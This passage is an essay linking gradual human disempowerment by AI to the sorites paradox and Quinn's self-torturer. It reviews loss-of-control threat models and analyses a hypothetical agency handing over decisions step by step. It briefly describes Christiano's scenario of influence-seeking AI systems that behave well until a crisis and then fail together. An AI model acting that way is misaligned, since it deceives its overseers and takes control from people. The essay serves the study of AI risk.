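# Imperceptible harms, the sorites paradox and the step-by-step handover of decisions to AI

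## How control could be lost without a decisive moment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over society, effectively for good, through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI systems. This could happen without any machine seizing power, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. In the better-known picture of AI catastrophe, one very capable system escapes its makers' control and quickly overpowers everyone else. In the gradual picture, each handover step, meaning one small transfer of decisions from people to AI systems, looks reasonable to whoever takes it. Any harm belongs to the whole handover series, the ordered run of steps from AI making no decisions to AI making all of them.

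Philosophers studied series like this long before anyone worried about AI. The oldest example, the sorites paradox, takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap. If that holds for every removal, the last remaining grain would still be a heap, which it plainly isn't. Later examples involve pain that rises by amounts nobody can feel, or crowds that together do great harm although no member seems to make a difference. They all challenge an assumption that most people make without noticing, that a disaster must include at least one step somebody should not have taken.

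### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothesis its fullest statement. It observes that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, boycott and complain, but also in good part because these systems need people. Firms need workers and pay them, and the workers spend their wages on things they want. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even an autocrat has reason to educate the population and to fear it. The paper uses "alignment" for how far a system gives people what they want. It calls alignment explicit when it comes from actions such as voting and boycotting, and implicit when it comes from dependence on human labour and thought. Every known society has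 had implicit alignment, so its contribution is easy to overlook.

AI that could do most human work would remove a government's need for its citizens' work and taxes. One precedent is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and can listen less to its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. A government funded by taxes on AI firms would be in a similar position, and an automated police force would have no officers who might refuse an order. The precedent is only partial, since oil states still depend on soldiers and on the loyalty of an elite.

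Trouble in one domain also spreads to the others. Suppose a government makes up for lost wages by redistributing the profits of AI. Citizens then depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two endpoints. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable and even rich but have little say over where society goes. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to secure land, energy or food.

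The early steps may look good. The paper includes a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Someone who judged each step by its effect on wages would approve of all the early ones.

### Catastrophes with and without a date

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On her decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, and society grows less able to recover from each new one, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The philosopher Toby Ord holds that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history", which seems to exclude a gradual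 catastrophe by definition. Kasirzadeh thinks this framing hides the accumulative route.

Her illustration is set in 2040, after deepfakes, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs have worn down trust and institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents, markets crash, riots follow and regional conflicts grow into wars. The accumulative catastrophe still happens at an identifiable time, but the blackout does its damage because society has gradually become fragile. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that requires no such event. In their account, the economy could still be growing when human influence runs out, and there may be no particular day on which that happens.

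Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described both a gradual and a sudden loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the gradual scenario, "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime rather than actual crime, or increasing wealth on paper rather than control over resources. People correct the measures for a while, but the system eventually becomes too complex for human reasoning to correct. In the sudden scenario, "going out with a bang", some AI systems have learned to seek influence. They behave well until a war or natural disaster weakens everyone, and then many of them fail at once. He also describes a quieter variant in which a general issues an order one day and nothing happens.

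Carl Shulman objected, in the comments on Christiano's original post (2019), that the in-between conditions are unstable. He argued that if AI systems are fairly well aligned, people will use them to build better ones and undo the damage, but if people have lost the power to undo it, the slide will continue to a near-total loss of control. Christiano had already allowed in the same exchange that the whimper might last only a short time, and he placed the blame at the point where things got out of control, before any robot army appears. If Shulman is right, a handover series has something like a threshold between recovery and near-total loss of control, even if nobody near it could tell which outcome they were heading for.

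### Why the steps might continue

Competition is the usual explanation for how control could be lost gradually. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to firms that don't. They expect the same pressure on states, which also risk military defeat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this could happen inside an organisation. AI systems start with emails and administrative tasks, then manage projects, and later supervise whole departments and supply chains. Once they set the pace, people can no longer follow the work and need still more AI to keep up. People eventually hand over control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each justified by savings of time or money.

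Competition explains why people take the next step, but not why they couldn't reverse the earlier ones. The accounts attribute that to dependence. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a thoroughly automated economy with a power grid, which no country can switch off without immense harm. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano said that once firms have delegated their work to something like 100 billion artificial employees, almost everyone who does anything in the world, counting the AI systems, will oppose a reversal.

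People also forget how to make the kinds of decisions they have handed over. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss of skill can start before the handover, because firms and workers have little reason to invest in training for tasks that they expect machines to take over. The lack of training weakens the human alternative and makes the expectation come true.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks that agreeing to stop deploying AI would be much harder than agreeing to stop developing more capable AI, which is already hard. A halt to deployment would bind every firm, office and government that could gain from using an existing system, while a halt to development binds a small number of laboratories.

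These arguments are about incentives and are supported mostly by historical analogy. Some AI companies have begun to measure the handover of their own research work to AI, so the arguments can be checked against data in one area.

### The missing opposition

The accounts so far describe a slide that meets little effective resistance. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this his main complaint against Kasirzadeh and against Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He grants that they improved on earlier scenarios by including politics, culture and the economy. But the only feedback he finds in their accounts is positive feedback, in which a change reinforces itself. He finds no negative feedback, which would slow or reverse the change, and no people who organise.

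He finds plenty of these in history. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded protective rules on AI. The workers AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to go different ways because their institutions differ. He therefore finds it plausible that events could take many paths, some ending in disempowerment and others in regulation, backlash or open conflict.

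Part of this criticism is mistaken, because the accounts it targets do consider resistance and recovery. Kasirzadeh draws her accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and she asks when negative feedback can no longer contain an escalation. Kulveit and colleagues expect protest to lose force, because a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down, and because unions lose their leverage once employers have an alternative to human labour. Christiano's story includes reform movements, which are poorly aimed, and states that slow down, which fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička himself concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt may strengthen the order it attacked.

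But the answer about protest works best for the late steps, when machines already do most of the policing and most of the work. Early on, people can still strike, vote and refuse, and it isn't obvious why they would wait. Someone who thinks control could be lost gradually has to argue that the early steps bring higher wages and cheaper services, so people have little to complain of until they have already lost their power. That is possible, but it depends on jobs disappearing late and in large numbers, rather than early, visibly and in well-organised trades. Neither side has evidence that settles the order of events.

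Jedlička accepts that the world could follow the gradual path for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts it. His objection is best read as a reason to think a handover series is less likely to run to its end. It doesn't bear on whether a completed series would contain a wrong step.

### An agency with 1,000 kinds of decision

A hypothetical public agency makes 1,000 kinds of decision, including who receives a housing benefit, which restaurant to inspect next, whom to hire, which appeals to uphold and how to divide the budget. It hands these over to AI systems one kind at a time. State *n* is the situation after *n* handovers. In state 0, officials decide everything. In state 1,000, AI systems decide everything, the officials who knew the work have left, and the minister learns what the agency is doing from summaries the systems write.

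There is a good argument for each step. The system is faster and cheaper than the officials and makes no more mistakes, and the other 999 kinds of decision stay where they were. For this agency, a catastrophe would mean that neither officials nor citizens could change what it does or take decisions back from the system. That would not be a catastrophe for society if it happened at only one agency, but the agency stands in for the ministries, courts, banks and firms that might all be doing the same. The example simplifies by fixing the order of the steps in advance and counting every kind of decision equally, though handing over appeals surely matters more than handing over parking permits.

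The puzzle then takes three lines:

1. State 0, in which people make all 1,000 kinds of decision, is acceptable.
2. No single handover step turns an acceptable state into a catastrophic one.
3. Therefore state 1,000, in which AI systems make all of them, is acceptable.

"Acceptable" has to mean "not catastrophic" for the conclusion to follow, since a state could be poor without being a catastrophe. A state also has to count as catastrophic as soon as the loss of control is irreversible, even if the agency still runs well and nobody has complained. On that reading the argument is valid. State 0 is acceptable by line 1, so state 1 is acceptable by line 2, and applying line 2 a thousand times shows that the final state is acceptable too.

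Anyone who thinks that state 0 is fine and state 1,000 is a catastrophe must reject line 2. In ordinary logic, this means that for some number *n*, perhaps 412, state *n* is acceptable and the next state is a catastrophe. Hardly anyone would defend a particular number, and theories of vagueness disagree about whether such a number exists.

Writers on AI approach this difficulty but mostly don't pursue it. Christiano claims in *What failure looks like* that there may be no definite point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. His claim is about recognition, so there could still be a definite point that everybody missed. Mowshowitz thinks the irrecoverable loss is probably in part a continuum, but he finds it meaningful to speak of a point of no return and doesn't rule out that it has already passed. Kasirzadeh puts the value of her critical thresholds outside the scope of her paper.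 Kulveit and colleagues treat the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question.

The puzzle also conflates two questions that can have different answers: whether some step in the series must be harmful, and whether there is a non-arbitrary place to stop. With speed limits, every extra kilometre per hour may add a little danger, yet nothing makes 50 a better limit than 51. Conversely, the agency might have an excellent reason to stop before its 400th handover, for example because that handover would be the first to cover appeals against the earlier automated decisions, even if the 400th step alone would hurt no one.

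Little published work seems to connect the philosophy of such series with AI. In their survey of related philosophy, Kulveit and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom on existential risks, an essay by Scott Alexander on automated corporations that trade only with one another, and Kasirzadeh, but nothing on vagueness or on harms that many people do together. Kasirzadeh's 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies* uses the image of a boiling frog and a comparison with greenhouse gas emissions, and takes its method from systems analysis. Much of the reasoning that applies ideas about heaps, pains and crowds to the agency in the following sections is therefore the author's own, and is worded to show this.

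## The heap: is there a first moment at which control is lost?

The agency puzzle depends on its second line, the claim that no single handover step turns an acceptable state into a catastrophic one. Philosophers call this kind of claim a tolerance principle. The heap puzzle has one too, that taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else. Most theorists of vagueness think such principles are false, and Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* treats this as common ground. These theorists disagree about how a principle can be false when nobody can point to a case in which it fails, and their explanations differ on whether the agency's officials lose control at a particular step.

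### The paradox in full

Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC, usually gets the credit for the paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised August 2025), the argument requires a series of cases ordered along some dimension relevant to whether a word applies, such as the number of grains for "heap". Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last.

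The states in the agency's series are ordered by how many kinds of decision AI systems make. For now, "in control" can mean that officials and citizens are able to change what the agency does. Replacing "acceptable" with "in control" turns the argument from the previous section into a chain of a thousand conditionals, each of the form "if people are in control in this state, they are in control in the next". The conclusion is that people are in control in state 1,000.

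An equally simple argument seems to show the opposite, that there must be a first moment at which control is lost. Officials and citizens are in control in state 0 but not in state 1,000. Any non-empty set of whole numbers has a smallest member, so there is a lowest-numbered state, *k*, in which they are not in control. They were still in control in state *k* − 1, so they lost control at step *k*. A theory of vagueness has to explain why both arguments look good.

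The first argument also works in reverse, so accepting it doesn't resolve the paradox. In state 1,000 the officials have lost control. Giving them back decisions about parking permits wouldn't restore it, and neither would giving them back any one further kind of decision. Repeating this step a thousand times implies that they had no control in state 0.

The paradox requires neighbouring stages to differ only slightly, which may not hold in a real handover. If one step is unusually large, such as giving up all the appeals, the tolerance principle isn't plausible there and people may be able to see where control is lost. The paradox is a threat only where the steps are much alike, so the rest of this section assumes they are.

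Suppose that everyone who knows the facts agrees that officials are in control up to state 399 and have lost control by state 700. In between, these people hesitate or disagree, although none of them is missing any information about staff, budgets or software. The step at which officials lose control could then be any of the 301 steps from 400 to 700. A philosopher can simply call state 550 a borderline case, but the agency has to decide whether to make the next handover. Elson calls a situation like this a practical sorites.

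### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists think vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Williamson (1994), in *Vagueness*, argues that removing one particular grain turns a heap into a non-heap, though we cannot know which grain it is. If he is right, line 2 is false because one particular step, perhaps the 548th, ends the officials' control. "Officials lost control at step 548" is then either true or false, but even a historian with complete records could not find out which.

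Williamson's explanation is that the meaning of a word depends on how all its speakers are disposed to use it, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. If people had used "control" slightly differently, the boundary would have been at step 547 or 553. Someone who correctly guessed 548 would have been lucky and wouldn't have known where the boundary was. We can know that officials are in control in one state only if they are also in control in the neighbouring states, which provides a margin for error.

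Wright (1995) argues in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that defenders of the epistemic view must explain both why we should believe that sharp boundaries exist and why we cannot know where they are. Williamson's margin for error is a serious answer to the second question. The first is harder, particularly for "loss of control". Speakers have used "heap" for centuries and mostly agree about it, while AI specialists have used "loss of control" only for a short time and in conflicting ways. Perhaps even that usage is enough to make one of the 301 steps the boundary, but it is difficult to see how.

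Epistemicism has the advantage of giving someone who has to act a familiar kind of problem. The agency is uncertain about a fact, as it might be about next year's budget, and can use probabilities. Suppose each of the 301 steps from 400 to 700 is equally likely to be the boundary, each handover saves 1 unit of money, and losing control costs the equivalent of 3,010 units. Each of those steps then saves 1 unit and carries a 1-in-301 chance of losing 3,010, which is an expected loss of 10. The agency should stop at state 399, with 399 units saved. If it continued to state 1,000, it would save 1,000 and lose 3,010.

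This calculation assigns the whole loss to the step at which the word "control" stops applying, which is implausible because that step resembles its neighbours. It also treats the uncertainty as factual. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, shows how much can depend on that. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if some condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and that the condition is a borderline case on which one's confidence is evenly divided. If the uncertainty is factual, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5, so a safe alternative worth 0.8 is better. If the uncertainty is about what matters morally, Williams would leave it out of the calculation. The outcome is then worth either 1 or 0, and the agent cannot tell whether it is better than the alternative. Williams leans towards treating the uncertainty in such cases as factual but knows of no compelling argument either way.

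### A boundary at no particular step

On the supervaluationist view, which Kit Fine defended in 1975, nobody has ever decided exactly where words like "heap" or "control" stop applying, so there is no hidden boundary to discover. Such a word can be made exact in many acceptable ways, and the example has 301 of them, one for each possible boundary. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

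"Officials lost control at step 548" is true on one way of making the word exact and false on the other 300, so it is neither true nor false. The same goes for every other step from 400 to 700. But "officials lost control at some step" is true on all 301 ways, so it is true. Line 2 is false on all 301, so it is false, even though no particular step makes it false. A supervaluationist could therefore insist that people lost control somewhere in a past handover series and decline to name the step without being evasive.

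Critics find it odd that a boundary could exist without being anywhere in particular. Fine replies, roughly, that the vagueness belongs to our language and not to the world. The agency's staff and software are in a definite condition at every step. Keefe, who also defends the view, accepts that it is counterintuitive but argues that it does better overall than its rivals.

The advice for someone who must act is less familiar, because there are no probabilities to work with. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops it from a machine imagined by Peter van Inwagen and called the Cabinet. A man named Alpha goes in, a man named Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha is entirely selfish. Before he goes in, a broker offers him an investment that will cost him a last party and make Omega rich. Williams puts numbers on the results:

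| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the machine gave Alpha a 50 per cent chance of survival, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. If his survival is indeterminate, there is no probability with which to weight the outcomes. Alpha would be treating Omega as someone else if he always refused and as himself if he always invested, though neither is settled. Williams thinks a fixed price above which Alpha invests makes sense only if vagueness is ignorance or a matter of degree. That leaves Alpha sometimes investing and sometimes refusing. Williams has in mind a rational agent who settles the indeterminate question arbitrarily and whose later choices are then constrained by that one.

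On this theory, the agency may put the boundary at any step from 400 to 700. If it picks step 520, it should stop after the 519th handover and not reopen the matter on the grounds that one more would make no difference. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* defends the view that no norms of rationality essentially link one time to another, which directly challenges this part of the theory. On that view, a minister who inherits the boundary at 520 would have no reason to respect it merely because a predecessor picked it. The minister could still have ordinary reasons to respect it, for example that staff have planned around it or that moving it once would make it easier to move again.

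### Losing control by degrees

Degree theorists allow a sentence to be partly true. In the example, "officials are in control" could be true to degree 1 in state 399, to degree 0 in state 700, and to degree (700 − *n*)/301 in each state *n* between them. In state 550 that comes to about 0.498. Each of the 301 steps makes it slightly less true that officials are in control, so they don't lose control at step 548 or at any other single step.

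This gives an attractive account of why the paradox is persuasive. In a logic that goes back to Jan Łukasiewicz, when the second half of a conditional is less true than the first, the conditional's degree of truth is 1 minus the difference. "If officials are in control in state 547, they are in control in state 548" therefore has a degree of 300/301, or about 0.997. Every conditional in the argument is true or very nearly true, so people accept them all, but the 301 small losses add up to a fall from 1 to 0. Some degree theorists conclude that the argument is valid but has premises that aren't quite true. Machina proposed instead that the conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as true as its weakest premise. By that test the argument is invalid, since its weakest premise has a degree of about 0.997 and its conclusion has a degree of 0.

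Degree theory and epistemicism can recommend the same action for different reasons. On the degree view, if harm grows in proportion to the loss of control, each step in the range is certain to cause the agency a loss of 10 units, which is 1/301 of 3,010. The epistemicist reached the same figure by multiplying a small chance by the full loss. An agency that cares only about expected value should stop at 399 on either view. An agency willing to gamble might go on if it accepted epistemicism, hoping that the next step isn't the boundary, but on the degree view it would be certain to lose 10 units.

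The theory's weak point is its use of exact numbers, because it isn't clear what it means for a sentence to be true to degree 0.498, or what would make that figure right and 0.51 wrong. The theory also assumes that all the states can be ranked on a single scale. Officials in one agency might still decide every appeal but no budgets, while officials in another decide every budget but no appeals. There may be no answer to which agency has more control.

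### Several correct answers

Another group of theorists looks at how speakers use vague words. Suppose an inspector goes through the states in order and says at each one whether officials are in control. She answers yes through state 560 and no at state 561. On a view Diana Raffman suggested in 1994, the inspector's use of "in control" changes as a whole at that point. If asked again about state 555, she would now say that officials had already lost control there. She never treats two neighbouring states differently at the same time, so she never notices crossing a boundary.

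If people judge real handovers in this way, anyone who concludes that control has been lost will tend to date the loss earlier than it seemed to anyone at the time. This is a guess about psychology, and nobody seems to have tested it on institutions. Critics of Raffman's proposal objected that it was only psychology, and that the paradox is about the states themselves, regardless of what an inspector says about them.

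Delia Graff Fara combined a similar idea with epistemicism. In her view there is a sharp boundary, but it moves with the speaker's interests and never falls between the two cases the speaker is comparing. A finance minister and a lawyer for benefit claimants could then draw the line for "control" at different steps and both be right.

Raffman's later theory, from 2014, allows several correct answers even when the interests are the same, because a vague word has many equally permissible stopping places. A competent speaker who goes down through the ages from 60 to 20 may stop calling ballerinas old at 33, at 32 or at 31 and a half. Each choice is arbitrary, and other speakers don't have to follow it. Auditors who put the loss of control at step 450 and at step 650 are both using "in control" properly, but an auditor who says that officials are still in control in state 800 is making a mistake.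 Line 2 is false on every permissible use, because each use has a last state in which the officials are in control.

On this view, the agency needn't be embarrassed about choosing a stopping place, because any place in the range is as good a use of the word as any other. The only error is failing to stop anywhere. Courts already face a similar choice. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, discusses an example by Timothy Endicott in which the law requires prosecution "within a reasonable time" and a long line of otherwise identical defendants have waited different numbers of days. Somewhere in that line, a court has to try one defendant and release the next. Endicott sees this as a real drawback, because the law fails to treat like cases alike. He also thinks an exact limit can be worse if the number doesn't reflect the reasons for having the law.

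### Where the borderline region begins

The worked example assumes that everyone agrees about state 399 and starts hesitating at state 400, but people would start hesitating at different steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on vagueness compares this to twilight, the borderline between day and night. Nobody can say exactly when twilight begins. Philosophers call this lack of a sharp edge to the borderline region higher-order vagueness.

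It causes trouble for most of the theories. The supervaluationist needs a definite list of acceptable ways to make "control" exact, and the degree theorist needs a last state in which "officials are in control" is fully true. Both seem to have replaced one sharp boundary with two. Making the boundary gradual helps only a little. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates "tall" with a threshold drawn at random from a bell curve centred on 180 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5. For the agency, a similar curve centred on step 550 with a standard deviation of 50 would have no abrupt start. Step 550 would have about a 1-in-125 chance of being the boundary, and step 400 about 1 in 11,000. But the curve still has an exact centre and width, which nothing in the use of the word seems to fix. Mark Sainsbury concluded that vague words have no boundaries at all, and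 that falling under one is more like being drawn towards a magnetic pole than like sitting in a pigeonhole.

Some philosophers doubt that higher-order vagueness exists. Raffman observed in 2005 that ordinary speakers don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that such phrases are confusing but meaningful. In *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings* (2013), Bobzien argues that those who find higher-order vagueness incoherent or illusory have confused it with a different kind of borderline borderline case.

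The dispute matters to anyone who hopes to avoid an arbitrary choice by being careful. The rule "stop while officials are still clearly in control" leaves the choice arbitrary, because "clearly in control" doesn't end at a definite step either. Caution still helps, though. An agency that stops at 370 when it could have stopped at 390 gives up the savings from twenty handovers, which is a much smaller mistake than stopping at 720.

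### Thresholds of meaning, value and cause

So far the boundary has been a threshold in the meaning of a word. People might also want to know whether the agency's condition becomes bad at some step, and whether there is a step after which nobody can reverse the handover. Both questions can have exact answers even when it is vague whether officials are in control.

Elson distinguishes binary desires from comparative ones. A binary desire is either satisfied or not. He imagines a shepherd, John, who gains 200 units of value from a finished cairn of 15 stones and nothing from an unfinished one. Each stone takes him half an hour and reduces his total by 4 units. With ten hours until nightfall, he should watch television for two and a half hours and then build the cairn, for a total of 140 units. John gains the 200 units only if the pile counts as a cairn, so if "cairn" is vague, it is also vague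 what he should do. A comparative desire is for more or less of something, such as more money or less pain, and has no point at which it is satisfied.

The value of control may well be comparative. Suppose each handover saves the agency 1 unit, while *n* handovers together do *n*²/600 units of harm, so that each step does slightly more harm than the one before. The net value, *n* − *n*²/600, is highest at state 300, where it is 150. That is a hundred steps before anyone would hesitate to say that officials are in control. The 301st step lowers the net value by 1/600 of a unit, far too little for anyone to notice. At state 600 the net value is back to zero, and by state 1,000 the agency has lost about 667 units. The example is artificial, but it shows that there can be an exact best place to stop even though "control" is vague, and that the first step past it may do almost no harm.

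Values can be vague too. Williams gives the example of a donor choosing between a charity for the homeless and one for the arts. The donor may know exactly how much good each would do, and there may still be no fact about how much art is worth one more night of someone sleeping rough. Likewise, there may be no fact about how many faster benefit payments are worth one wrongly rejected appeal. If so, the best stopping point is vague even for someone who has defined "control" exactly.

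There can be a precise step after which a loss of control can't be prevented, even if the word "control" is vague. Suppose one of the agency's 1,000 specialists leaves with each handover, and the agency needs at least 650 to train new ones. Step 351 leaves it with 649. The officials still direct everything the agency does, and everyone would say that they are in control, but the remaining specialists will retire and nobody will be able to replace them. An agency that watched only for doubts about whether the word "control" still applied would notice nothing for another fifty steps.

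There may be no threshold of this causal kind. If reversal would take six months from state 100, four years from state 500 and thirty years from state 900, it just gets slower and more expensive, and "irreversible" becomes another vague word. Writers on AI often assume a threshold, however. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, include a trigger point in their summary of the accumulative route, and Shulman's claim that in-between conditions are unstable would also imply something like one. Whether a threshold exists depends on training, contracts and competition, and no theory of vagueness can settle it. Asgeirsson similarly argues that respectable slippery-slope arguments aren't sorites arguments, because they rest on evidence about what is likely to follow from a first step.

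The earlier definition of a catastrophe for the agency therefore required both a loss of "control" and a particular cause, the failure of reversal. The point at which both conditions hold might be sharp if reversal fails suddenly, or blurred if reversal only gets harder.

### Whose control, and over what

Specialists don't agree on what "loss of control" means. This is a separate problem from vagueness, because a term with several definitions can have several boundaries, each of them blurred. Barrett and colleagues surveyed the definitions. The code of practice for general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act concerns people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

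The agency could have lost control under one definition but not the other. Suppose that in state 900 an engineer can still switch off every model, but nobody is left who could pay the benefits the next morning. People have arguably kept control of the models in the sense of the EU code. But they have no clear path back to running the agency, and the report's definition of lost control might apply if nobody is directing the systems. The survey also covers passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, and a disagreement about whether losing control is a harm in itself or only a dangerous condition that may lead to harm. A better definition wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because it is about value.

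Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three outcomes by the kind of power involved. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build a good life, including food, shelter and friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses influence over the shape of civilisation. The last two come in degrees, so it may be more useful to ask how far they have gone than when they began. Domination may start much earlier, because on one view AI systems dominate people if they could control them, even if they never do. Bales mostly considers AI systems that actively seize power, but he notes that many systems with limited goals, each using its power in minor ways, might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people, a possibility he leaves for separate work.

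Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely define control. Their paper, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires being able to revise the goals, a working loop of observing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose goals fit the overall ones. The paper also mentions an argument that humanity cannot lose control because it never had any. This argument resembles the attempt by a few philosophers, including Peter Unger, to solve the sorites by denying that there are any heaps. Both avoid the boundary by giving up the distinction that people wanted to draw.

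The new definition doesn't remove the paradox, because "reliably" is itself vague. An agency that achieves its goals 95 per cent of the time is reliable and one that achieves them 5 per cent of the time isn't, but a single percentage point never seems to matter. Chin and colleagues make a more useful observation, that control is relative to who has it and at what level. In state 550 the minister may still set the agency's budget and get the results she wants, while a claimant has no way to make anyone reconsider a wrong decision. She clearly has control and he clearly doesn't. Some of the disagreement about whether people have lost control in state 550 could come from not specifying which people, and doing so would resolve it.

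## The self-torturer: can every step be worth taking and the whole be a disaster?

The calculation that put the agency's best stopping point at state 300 assumed that savings and harms can be measured on one scale and added. If they can, some handovers do more harm than good, even if nobody notices which ones. The philosopher Warren Quinn described an apparent exception, in which a man takes a thousand steps, has a good reason for each, and ends up in a condition he would give up a fortune to escape.

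### Quinn's device

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a portable medical device that passes an electric current through its wearer's body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the wearer cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. A man, the self-torturer, agrees to wear it. At the start of each week he may try out different settings and compare them, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either leaves it there or advances it by one setting, which earns him $10,000. Once he has advanced the dial, he can never turn it back.

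Reaching setting 1,000 takes at least 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, and earns him $10 million. By then he is in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, points out that the pain at any one moment needn't be especially intense, because constant pain for the rest of a long life can ruin that life. The man can foresee all this, because the comparison sessions let him sample the worst settings before he has advanced at all.

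He prefers each setting to the one before it, all the way up to 1,000, yet he also prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences are therefore cyclic, which violates transitivity, the rule that when A is preferable to B, and B to C, A must also be preferable to C. Quinn adds that no one could identify the first setting the man likes less than 0, or even the first at which his preference becomes unclear. The term "in control" similarly has no sharp boundary.

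### Why the preferences seem reasonable

The man feels no difference between settings 300 and 301, however often he switches between them in a session, and $10,000 is a lot of money. The current harms him only through the discomfort it causes, so a step that adds no discomfort seems to do him no harm. His preference for 0 over 1,000 is just as easy to understand. Quinn concluded that we can't dismiss such preferences as irrational merely because they are intransitive. He saw rationality as serving whatever preferences a person has. Portmore defends this starting point in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* He argues that we want to know how the man should act given the preferences he has, so telling him to get new ones evades the question, and he may not be able to change them anyway.

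Quinn thought that most of us resemble the self-torturer, because we like to eat but also care about our appearance. White's example is a doughnut shop on his way to the train. One more doughnut would make practically no difference to his weight, health or bank account, however many he has already eaten.

Quinn was criticizing the standard theory of rational choice. He thought that, under this theory, the man should turn the dial every week, so a well-informed person who followed it would end up torturing himself. He concluded that the theory needed revising and proposed making a plan and keeping to it.

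Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, reply that no such advice follows from the theory, under which intransitive preferences are irrational and should be reconsidered. The usual reason is that a trader could exploit someone who has them, using what philosophers call a money pump. If a trader charged the self-torturer one cent for each exchange he preferred, from 0 up to 1,000 and then back to 0, the self-torturer would end with the same pain and fortune as at the start, less $10.01 for the 1,001 exchanges. His dial doesn't actually turn back, so this trader couldn't exploit him, but his preferences would still leave him with an outcome he likes less than the one he started with.

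### Differences that no single comparison reveals

Much of the case against Quinn concerns the claim that neighbouring settings feel the same. The philosopher Richard Chappell distinguished two meanings of this claim in a blog post, *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011). It could mean that the man can't tell the settings apart, or that the experiences are identical. Identity is transitive, so if 0 felt exactly like 1, 1 exactly like 2, and so on, then 0 would feel exactly like 1,000, which it doesn't. The pain must therefore increase between some two neighbouring settings, even though the man can't detect the increase by comparing them. Chappell concluded that there is a best setting and the man just doesn't know where it is, much as epistemicists think that a heap has a boundary nobody can find.

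The man may be able to detect some of these increases indirectly. If he can tell 3 from 1 but not from 2, he has learned that 1 and 2 differ. No size of increment can rule this out for every pair, although one commenter objected that Quinn does rule it out and could always make the increments smaller. Suppose that neighbouring settings always gave the same result when compared with any third setting. The man can't tell 0 from 1, so he couldn't tell 0 from 2 either, or from 3, and so on up to 1,000, which he can in fact tell from 0.

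Repeated trials offer another way to find a difference. In Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), *Self torture and group beneficence*, and later in the paper by Voorhoeve and Binmore, each setting has a set of probabilities for what its wearer will report. The man might describe the same setting differently on different occasions, because of random processes in his nervous system. Voorhoeve and Binmore, who call the wearer Alice, give this illustration:

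| | Setting 10 | Setting 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Chance of reporting no discomfort | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Chance of reporting slight discomfort | 0.18 | 0.19 |

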